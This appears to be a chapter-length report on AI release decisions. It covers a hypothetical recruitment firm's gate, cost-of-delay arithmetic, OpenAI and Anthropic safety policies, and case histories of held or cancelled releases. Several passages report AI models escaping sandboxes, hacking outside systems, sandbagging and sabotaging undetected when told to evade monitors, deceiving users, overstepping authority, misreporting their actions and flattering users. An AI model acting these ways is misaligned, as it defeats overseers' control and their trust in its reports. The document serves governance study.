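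Pendse and colleagues add ideas from actors, therapists and war photographers. Actors use small routines to leave a role behind, and a red teamer could similarly keep a separate account for attacks and close it at the end of the day. Managers could vary people's assignments and employ support staff who know the work. Confidentiality agreements should leave testers free to talk about how the job affects them, even if they can't discuss what they found. Nobody has tested these measures on red teamers, but most cost little.

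Automation means fewer people have to write disturbing prompts, but someone still has to read the results. Feffer and colleagues used software for all their attacks and still came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the output.

The recruitment firm's testers will see milder material, but a past applicant may still be upset by contemptuous remarks about her own career break. The firm should tell her beforehand what she might see, stop for a break after 45 minutes, and pay her in full if she leaves early. Contractors often lack the health benefits that employees have, so the budget should cover counselling for all the testers.

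## Setting up the decision to release or hold back

By week 24 the recruitment firm's executives have the auditor's report, with the results of the fairness test and the red team, and customers expect the assistant in two weeks. The executives still have to decide whether any of the faults in the report is bad enough to stop the launch. If they first discuss that now, the promised date will strongly influence their decision. A release gate is a point at which named people must decide whether to allow a release, based on specified evidence. Setting one up means that most of the argument about what should stop a launch happens before anyone knows the results.

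### The parts of a release gate

The firm's executives write these rules in weeks 1–3:

| Part | Rule at the recruitment firm |
|---|---|
| Evidence due by a date | The auditor delivers her report by the end of week 23; if it is late, the launch waits |
| Thresholds | The launch stops by default if the latest selection-rate ratio is below 0.8 or a fault graded "high" remains |
| Named deciders | The executive in charge of the product and the executive to whom the auditor reports must both agree to release |
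| Right to stop or escalate | The auditor can halt the launch and take her reasons to the board |
| Written reason | One page gives the decision, the evidence and any disagreement |
| Conditions for lifting a hold | The deciders name the repair, the retest result they need, who runs the retest and when they will meet again |

Late evidence must delay the launch automatically. Otherwise, a team could avoid an awkward result by running out of time to test. But a due date can also make the evidence worse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to require tests for dangerous abilities every three months. It records in its log of policy changes that it finished one round three days late, and that it extended the interval to six months in 2024 to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). When OpenAI updated its release rules in 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly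 shortened its safety reviews. A gate should therefore set the amount of testing as well as the date, including the red team's 280 hours at the recruitment firm.

A company needs to set thresholds before it sees the results, because people who have worked on a product for 23 weeks will easily persuade themselves that 0.78 is close enough to 0.8. But a test can be faulty, so the company may not want to decide on the score alone. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for models that could cause catastrophic harm, uses test scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have a dangerous ability. An internal group then judges all the evidence together. This is reasonable, but a group under pressure can use its judgement to explain away a bad score. The recruitment firm could let its deciders be stricter than the threshold but require a written reason for being more lenient.

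Some results will be unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its controls on an unreleased model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the highest threshold for hacking ability. The recruitment firm can apply the same caution by treating a fault as "high" whenever its two graders disagree, until the specialist settles the grade.

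A hold with no conditions for lifting it tends to end when someone powerful loses patience. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which research resumed one workload at a time as each met new security requirements. Most product launches go ahead when there is doubt, but for the most serious alarms from its monitoring, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

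### Between release and cancellation

Most findings call for something between launching and cancelling. Executives who see only those two choices will usually launch, because cancelling throws away months of work.

| Option | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short hold | The team knows the repair and can retest it in weeks | The firm may miss its customers' hiring season |
| Limited access | The harm depends on who uses the system | Careful early users may never trigger the fault |
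| Removing a feature | The fault lies in one part of the product | Somebody may restore the feature without a new test |
| Extra monitoring | Harm builds up slowly and the firm can put it right | It finds a problem only after it has started |
| Staged release | The firm suspects faults that appear only with heavy use | The first customers' applicants take the risk for everyone else |

Removing a feature is often the cheapest option. If the assistant's paragraphs about applicants are sometimes demeaning, the firm can launch with scores and recommendations only. The paragraphs should then have to pass a separate release review, or an engineer may switch them back on in a routine update.

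Monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. The recruitment firm's weekly run of 200 test CVs costs far less, but it needs a named person who will read the results and can switch the assistant off.

The number of cases handled should determine when a staged release expands, because a month without reported faults is weak evidence if hardly anyone used the product. Suppose a fault affects one CV in 1,000. A first stage of 500 CVs has only a 39% chance of including at least one affected CV, while 3,000 CVs have a 95% chance. Somebody still has to recognise the fault when it occurs. The firm could have recruiters read a sample of rejected CVs at each stage, since rejected applicants rarely learn why the assistant turned them down.

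Companies can combine these options. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it monitored the model's tool use for harmful behaviour and had trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged by the company as high-risk.

### What an alarm justifies

Suppose the executives think, before the final tests, that there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw in the assistant. The tests catch 70% of such flaws and raise a false alarm for 10% of sound products. Among 10,000 products like this one, the results would be:

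| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| No serious flaw | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,300 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

After an alarm, the chance of a serious flaw is 350 ÷ 1,300, or 27%. Even though the tests are fairly good, most alarms are false because sound products are much more common than seriously flawed ones. After a pass, the chance is 150 ÷ 8,700, or 1.7%.

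An engineer could fairly tell the executives that the alarm is probably false. That doesn't settle the matter, because a 27% chance of a very harmful flaw can justify a long delay. Suppose a delay would cost $12 million, mainly in contracts lost by missing the hiring season, and would let the engineers find and fix 80% of real flaws. If *H* is the harm that an unfixed flaw would do, the delay is worth its cost when:

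0.269 × 0.80 × *H* > $12 million

*H* > $56 million, approximately

After a pass, the same delay would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded about $870 million.

A figure like $56 million means little until someone divides it by the number of people affected. If the flaw would deprive 20,000 qualified applicants of an interview, the figure comes to about $2,800 per applicant. The executives can then discuss whether losing an interview does that much damage, which is easier than discussing the total.

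The 5% starting chance is a guess, and the answer depends on it. With a starting chance of 2%, the harm would have to exceed $120 million, and with 10%, it would have to exceed only about $34 million. A second test can help more than arguing further about the guess. If an equally good and independent test also raises an alarm, the chance of a flaw rises to 72% and the break-even harm falls to about $21 million. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls to 11% and the break-even harm rises to about $137 million. A quick retest could change the decision if the harm is between those two figures. It would add little if it used the same CVs and graders, because it would probably repeat the first test's mistakes.

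The calculation also changes when the firm has a third option. Suppose it could launch with only two customers, whose recruiters agree to read every CV. This limited launch would cost $3 million and prevent 60% of the expected harm. It is better than a full launch if the harm would exceed about $19 million, and the full delay becomes the best choice only above about $167 million. If the harm would be $100 million, executives who compared only the full launch and the full delay would choose to delay, even though the limited launch would be better.

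None of this allows the firm to break the law for profit. If the executives know that the assistant unlawfully disadvantages older applicants, they cannot weigh that against $12 million. The firm must therefore apply the thresholds first and use the calculation only for cases the thresholds don't settle.

### Releases that nobody can take back

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for download, after which they cannot recall or repair the copies, watch how people use them or cut off someone who misuses them. Users can also retrain a copy so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

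So a flaw can keep causing harm for as long as people keep their copies. Suppose it causes $2 million of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three months, the harm totals $6 million, and a $12 million delay would not have been worth it. If people go on using downloaded copies for five years, the harm totals $120 million, more than twice the $56 million needed to justify the delay.

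Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new review, even if the model has already passed one for use over the internet, and testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might. The company regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. When they do, the developer of a hosted model can test it again and add protections, but if the weights have been published, a new test comes too late for the developer to add them.

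*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, treats misuse of hosted models as a fairly low-stakes problem for the same reason. Small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument depends on good monitoring and on the first serious misuse being small.

Publishing weights has benefits, including some for the recruitment firm. Its engineers could inspect and alter the model, and no supplier could change it without telling them. Unannounced changes by a supplier were the failure that scored highest in the auditor's analysis. The case for caution is therefore strongest for models with dangerous abilities. A developer can also host a model for some months before publishing the weights, but it can't withdraw them once they are published.

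### Who suffers the harm and who pays for the delay

The calculation treats a dollar of harm the same whoever suffers it, but in practice the firm pays for the delay while rejected applicants suffer most of the harm. Suppose a flaw would do $100 million of harm, and the firm would bear a tenth of it through lawsuits and lost customers. After an alarm, the delay prevents an expected $21.5 million of harm, well above its $12 million cost. But it saves the firm only about $2.2 million, so an executive who looks only at the firm's accounts will launch. The total harm would have to exceed about $557 million for that executive to choose the delay. This is the main reason to involve someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch in the decision.

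The $12 million cost of delay also needs checking. Part of it is revenue that would go to a competitor, which hurts the firm but is not a loss to society. But a delay can harm applicants if the assistant is fairer than the recruiters' current methods.

Customers might also buy a rival's untested tool instead. If three-quarters of the harm would then happen anyway, the delay prevents only a quarter as much harm, and the break-even harm rises from $56 million to about $223 million. The rival can make the same calculation about the recruitment firm, so both may launch flawed products, each correctly believing that its own delay would achieve little. The largest AI developers face this problem with much higher stakes, and their release rules now take it into account.

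### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, with two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

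The decision takes three steps:

1. Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs further study.
2. For a model that has crossed one, a Safeguards Report lists how severe harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those protections work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower conditions.
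3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it.

This has most of the parts of a good gate, but the standard for passing is loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the level of assurance required is very unclear. The group also depends on the staff who prepare its reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, which the company disputes.

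For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt ends. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after stating that Astra might have reached that level.

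If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is partly sound, because strict safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use another. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weaker than it looks, because the rival has already failed to take comparable care. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could stay slightly more protective than the least careful one while standards fell across the industry.

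### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, went further by committing the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

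Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment in a rewrite on 24 February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, but it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards alone. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

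| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
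| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when commercial pressure to release is likely to be greatest. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

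Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. It argues that the others would carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He still wants the field to slow down, and proposes laws that would limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

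In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no AI developer's safety promises are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

The critics have a strong point about timing. A promise to pause matters only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and competition is the most predictable such reason. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while careless rivals carry on, had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

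Anthropic's argument about rivals may still be correct. If it is, the original promise was a mistake, and keeping it in the policy until it applied would have misled people. The new policy also adds checks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, must approve the risk report when the company relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The company must also say publicly when it thinks a model poses a high risk in absolute terms.

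These checks make a risky release more visible but don't prevent it. A developer's threshold is therefore good evidence of what the company will examine and report, but much weaker evidence that it will hold back a release. California can penalise a large developer for breaking the safety framework it publishes under state law, but this adds limited certainty because Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with such legal requirements in separate documents.

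### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a release. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without them, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, jointly approve risk reports and the release plans that follow from them. The officer might therefore be able to stop a release by withholding approval, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two.

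The practitioners at the workshop held by Rakova and colleagues wanted something stronger. Several groups thought a company should first ask whether an AI system is appropriate at all, and that work must stop if the answer is no. As Partnership on AI's *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity* summarises it, they wanted veto power at many levels:

- individual employees, with whistleblower protection
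- internal committees with members from several disciplines
- outside investors and board members

They thought the most important feature was that nobody could use "other considerations" as a reason to overrule a decision to stop. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also imagined a future in which companies required a responsible AI review before releasing any new feature. This is what people who do the work hope for, and neither the workshop nor the interviews tested whether vetoes lead to better decisions.

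Giving several reviewers a veto guards against one who misses a flaw or gives in to pressure, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each catches 70% of serious flaws and objects to 10% of sound products. If any one of them can stop a release, together they will stop about 97% of flawed products and 27% of sound ones. A company that cancelled a product at every objection would lose more than a quarter of its sound ones, and its managers would soon take the veto away.

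A veto should start a hold that ends only when new evidence resolves the objection. This meets the practitioners' main condition, because an approaching launch date is not evidence about the fault, so it cannot end the hold. A mistaken objection also causes less delay, since a good retest can lift the hold in days.

At the recruitment firm, the auditor can stop the launch if a fault graded "high" remains or if required evidence is missing. An engineer or the specialist can ask her to do so, and she must answer in writing. The two executives cannot lift her hold, but the board can, after reading the retest results and hearing from her in person. If the directors decide to launch without a successful retest, they must sign the written reason themselves.

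## Release delays on record: what triggered them and what followed

Outsiders rarely hear about decisions like the one the recruitment firm's executives face in week 24. Most documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose releases journalists follow closely. The table lists six of their decisions alongside three about more ordinary products.

| Case | What was wrong, and who found it | What the company held | For how long | What followed |
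|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a text generator (OpenAI, 2019) | OpenAI's staff feared convincing fake news and spam | The larger versions | Nearly nine months | Every version, in stages |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI, 2025) | OpenAI wanted more tests but announced no particular fault | The whole release | About three weeks, after an earlier delay | Two models with published weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | The model could exploit security flaws as well as find them | General access | About two months | A safer version in June |
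| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | OpenAI's tests showed dangerous hacking ability | Parts of its training, and its release | 27 days from announcement to release | Astra, with its hacking functions restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | OpenAI's tests showed deception and unauthorised actions | The whole release | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | Anthropic wanted better security and named no fault | The first stage of training | At least six weeks | Nothing yet |
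| Hiring tool (Amazon, by 2017) | Amazon's staff found bias against women | The whole tool | For good | Nothing |
| Recall, a Windows feature (Microsoft, 2024) | Outside researchers found that it exposed private data | The whole feature | About ten months | A more secure version that users must switch on |
| Face recognition on police cameras (Axon, 2019) | An outside ethics board found it too unreliable | The feature | More than six years | A police trial in Canada |

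In all nine cases the company made the final decision itself, usually without saying which manager had made it. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, differs from these cases because the US government forced its withdrawal in June 2026, so it doesn't show what a company does when its own tests find a fault and nobody can compel it to act.

### Two early holds on model weights

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a version with less than a tenth as many weights as the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already published their own replication of the full model in August. The staged release gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI could control access to the full model only until someone else built an equivalent.

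OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the first delay that the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. He gave a safety reason only for the second. All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", and that he did not know how long the extra tests would take.

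Before publishing two models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these copies fell short of its High threshold. This was a sensible use of a short delay, because publication was irreversible. But counting the whole wait since June as a safety delay would give OpenAI too much credit.

### Two models that could hack

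Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies. MacRumors (2026) reports that Apple is among them and attributes the restriction to the model's potential to exploit the flaws it finds. Limited access lets defenders repair their software before criminals get a comparable tool, and Anthropic still gains important users. When Anthropic released a safer version in June, one of its product managers called the company "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

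The events that led to the hold on GPT-6 Astra began in July 2026, when two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking skill. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards) on its latest models for two weeks.

Astra had no part in the breach. But on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day. Later tests confirmed the ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

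OpenAI held different parts of the work for different periods:

- A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August.
- Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.
- The release came on 3 September, with the advanced hacking functions open only to a small group of testers.

OpenAI had not announced a release date, so we can't tell from this how long it delayed the release. The 27 days in the table are only the time between the warning and the launch. The staged release was also quick. Selected organisations got Astra first, and paying users were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

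OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests where people tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, the models had very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

These figures show that Astra was safer than an older model, but not that the delay made it safer. OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to work that began in the earliest stage of Astra's training. The changes OpenAI made to its research systems during those weeks are better evidence of the delay's effect. They included stricter isolation from the internet and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools.

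At launch, Astra was still harder to monitor than Sol because it was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI released Astra while still investigating this problem, partly because the model broke fewer safety rules than Sol when it wasn't told to evade monitoring.

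### A cancelled model and its successor

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped it, and OpenAI confirmed this later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

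Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authority, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. This made the faults matter more, because people who watch a model less depend more on its reports of what it did.

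Outside researchers mostly approved of the halt, and several gave their views in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies groups of AI agents, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying problem.

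This warning is relevant to OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The company published the safety report for both models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. If the models launched that day, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than OpenAI had planned.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. But the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

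OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra. Seven weeks later, the company released another model that was also worse in one aspect of reporting. The two decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.1 may have been much worse and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or accepted a milder form of it.

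The cancellation also applied to a single model. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model from the same generation. The tests it lists include one for whether the model deceives users.

### What Anthropic's six weeks apply to

Anthropic also restricted its work after its models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning. Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July and the pauses on 1 September.

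On 30 November Amodei announced several more holds in his essay, and press accounts disagree about them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. But in the essay passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the six weeks clearly apply to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The essay treats the other holds separately.

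| What Anthropic held | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the weights, and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve | The filters that detect misuse were not good enough |
| Full use of one model by its own staff | Not stated | More testing and stronger monitoring |
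| Use of each new frontier model in research on stronger models | 14 days after training, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

The six weeks are therefore not strictly a release delay. Customers will notice no difference until the date the model would otherwise have been ready, and Anthropic could make up some of the time in later stages. The hold on general release is a true release delay and has already pushed back some launches, but Amodei does not say how long the hold is or name the models.

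*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly reports the six-week delay and Amodei's statement that no security incident caused it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and been ready to use its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators, who could check what the computers were doing in those weeks.

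### Delays of ordinary products

Amazon's case is the closest to the recruitment firm's. From 2014 a team there built software that gave job applicants one to five stars. According to a Reuters investigation in 2018, staff discovered within about a year that it marked women down for technical jobs. The team had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it penalised CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers made it ignore such words but could not be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Executives lost hope in the project and disbanded the team by early 2017.

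The tool also often recommended unqualified people, so Amazon gave up little by cancelling it. Deciding whether to cancel a biased tool that picked excellent engineers would have tested the company's principles more.

Microsoft's Recall takes frequent screenshots that the user can search later. Microsoft planned to launch it in June 2024, but security researchers who got hold of an early version found within a few weeks that other software could easily read the stored text. Microsoft postponed the launch days before it was due. It then encrypted the data, turned the feature off by default, and made Recall generally available in April 2025. An internal red team should have found the flaw earlier, and fixing it took Microsoft ten months.

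Axon, which makes body cameras and Taser weapons for police, set up an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 it followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. Three years later the board voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. In December 2025 police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

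The same board therefore succeeded once and failed once. The public learned about the failure because the board openly criticised the drone plan and disclosed its vote when Axon announced the project. Most employees who lose such an argument can't speak publicly about it without risking their jobs.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

Companies have also released models after hurried tests or without publishing the results. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results.

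In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. Automated tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. After the release the model flattered people so heavily that it praised dangerous decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company admitted it should have listened to the testers, and promised to treat problems such as deception as possible reasons to block a launch. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of problem 17 months later. It is hard to know whether the promise influenced that decision, but the cancellation is a plausible example of recoupling after a public failure.

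Three other models launched in 2025 without a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling it experimental, and published a short first report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no report, saying the model was not one of its most advanced. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

When a company does not publish a report, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model carefully or not at all. California has required large developers to publish such reports since January 2026, so those that do not now risk a fine.

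### What seems to explain the delays

More dangerous findings do not reliably lead to longer delays. OpenAI released Astra within a month but cancelled GPT-6.1, which misreported its work, even though Astra's hacking ability could do far more damage. This is possibly because a company can restrict access to a dangerous skill, while a model's tendency to deceive affects everything customers use it for.

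OpenAI may also have been judging each model against the one before. GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 Astra on the two evaluations that Jain mentioned, while GPT-6.2 did about as well as Astra on most evaluations. This standard is easy to apply, but it is too low if the earlier model was badly aligned, as Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was.

A recent incident better explains the delays, at least in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training soon after their own models had broken into or interfered with outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the Hugging Face breach changed how AI developers thought about building larger models safely. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs in which models used tools. The breach probably exposed a gap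 that staff could have found earlier if someone had given them the time.

Incidents do not explain every release delay or restriction, though. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the breach, and Amodei denies that an incident caused the November delay.

Political attention rose in the same months, so its effect is hard to isolate. In August the US government was working out how to evaluate models before their release, and OpenAI voluntarily told it about the plan to delay Astra. Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Amodei's essay appeared less than a month after elections in which many voters had turned against AI companies. A company that expects regulation has reason to show that it can restrain itself and to try to influence the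 rules. But Amazon dropped its hiring tool when hardly any politicians were interested in the subject.

A company should lose less by delaying a release when it leads its rivals, and Anthropic's policy commits it to a delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. In November, Amodei did not claim such a lead and described American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. The decision to delay therefore seems to go further than the policy requires, although Anthropic may privately think it is further ahead than it admits.

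The commercial evidence is mixed. OpenAI reports that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about disaster. But a delay can help sales. OpenAI protected its reputation with the customers it most wanted when it cancelled GPT-6.1, because businesses don't want an agent that opens accounts without permission and lies about it.

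Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, 11 days after they began trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed by the delay, but it doesn't prove that they liked it, because the prices of newly listed shares swing widely for many reasons.

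The companies also had something else to sell during nearly all of these delays. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1, and had added two cheaper models the week before. Anthropic kept selling its existing models. OpenAI's open-weight model would have brought in no direct sales, and Amazon had no outside customers for its hiring tool. None of these companies gave up its main source of income because of a test result. The recruitment firm is in a worse position because it may have nothing else to offer its customers for months if it misses their hiring season.

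These explanations overlap too much to separate with only nine cases. At most, the cases suggest that a company is more likely to hold a release when something has just gone wrong in public and it loses little by waiting. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on voluntary delays, since the hardest decisions will come when nothing has gone wrong yet and the company has a lot to lose by waiting.

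### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety as well as harm it, and calls this the "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks these new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He also accepts that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

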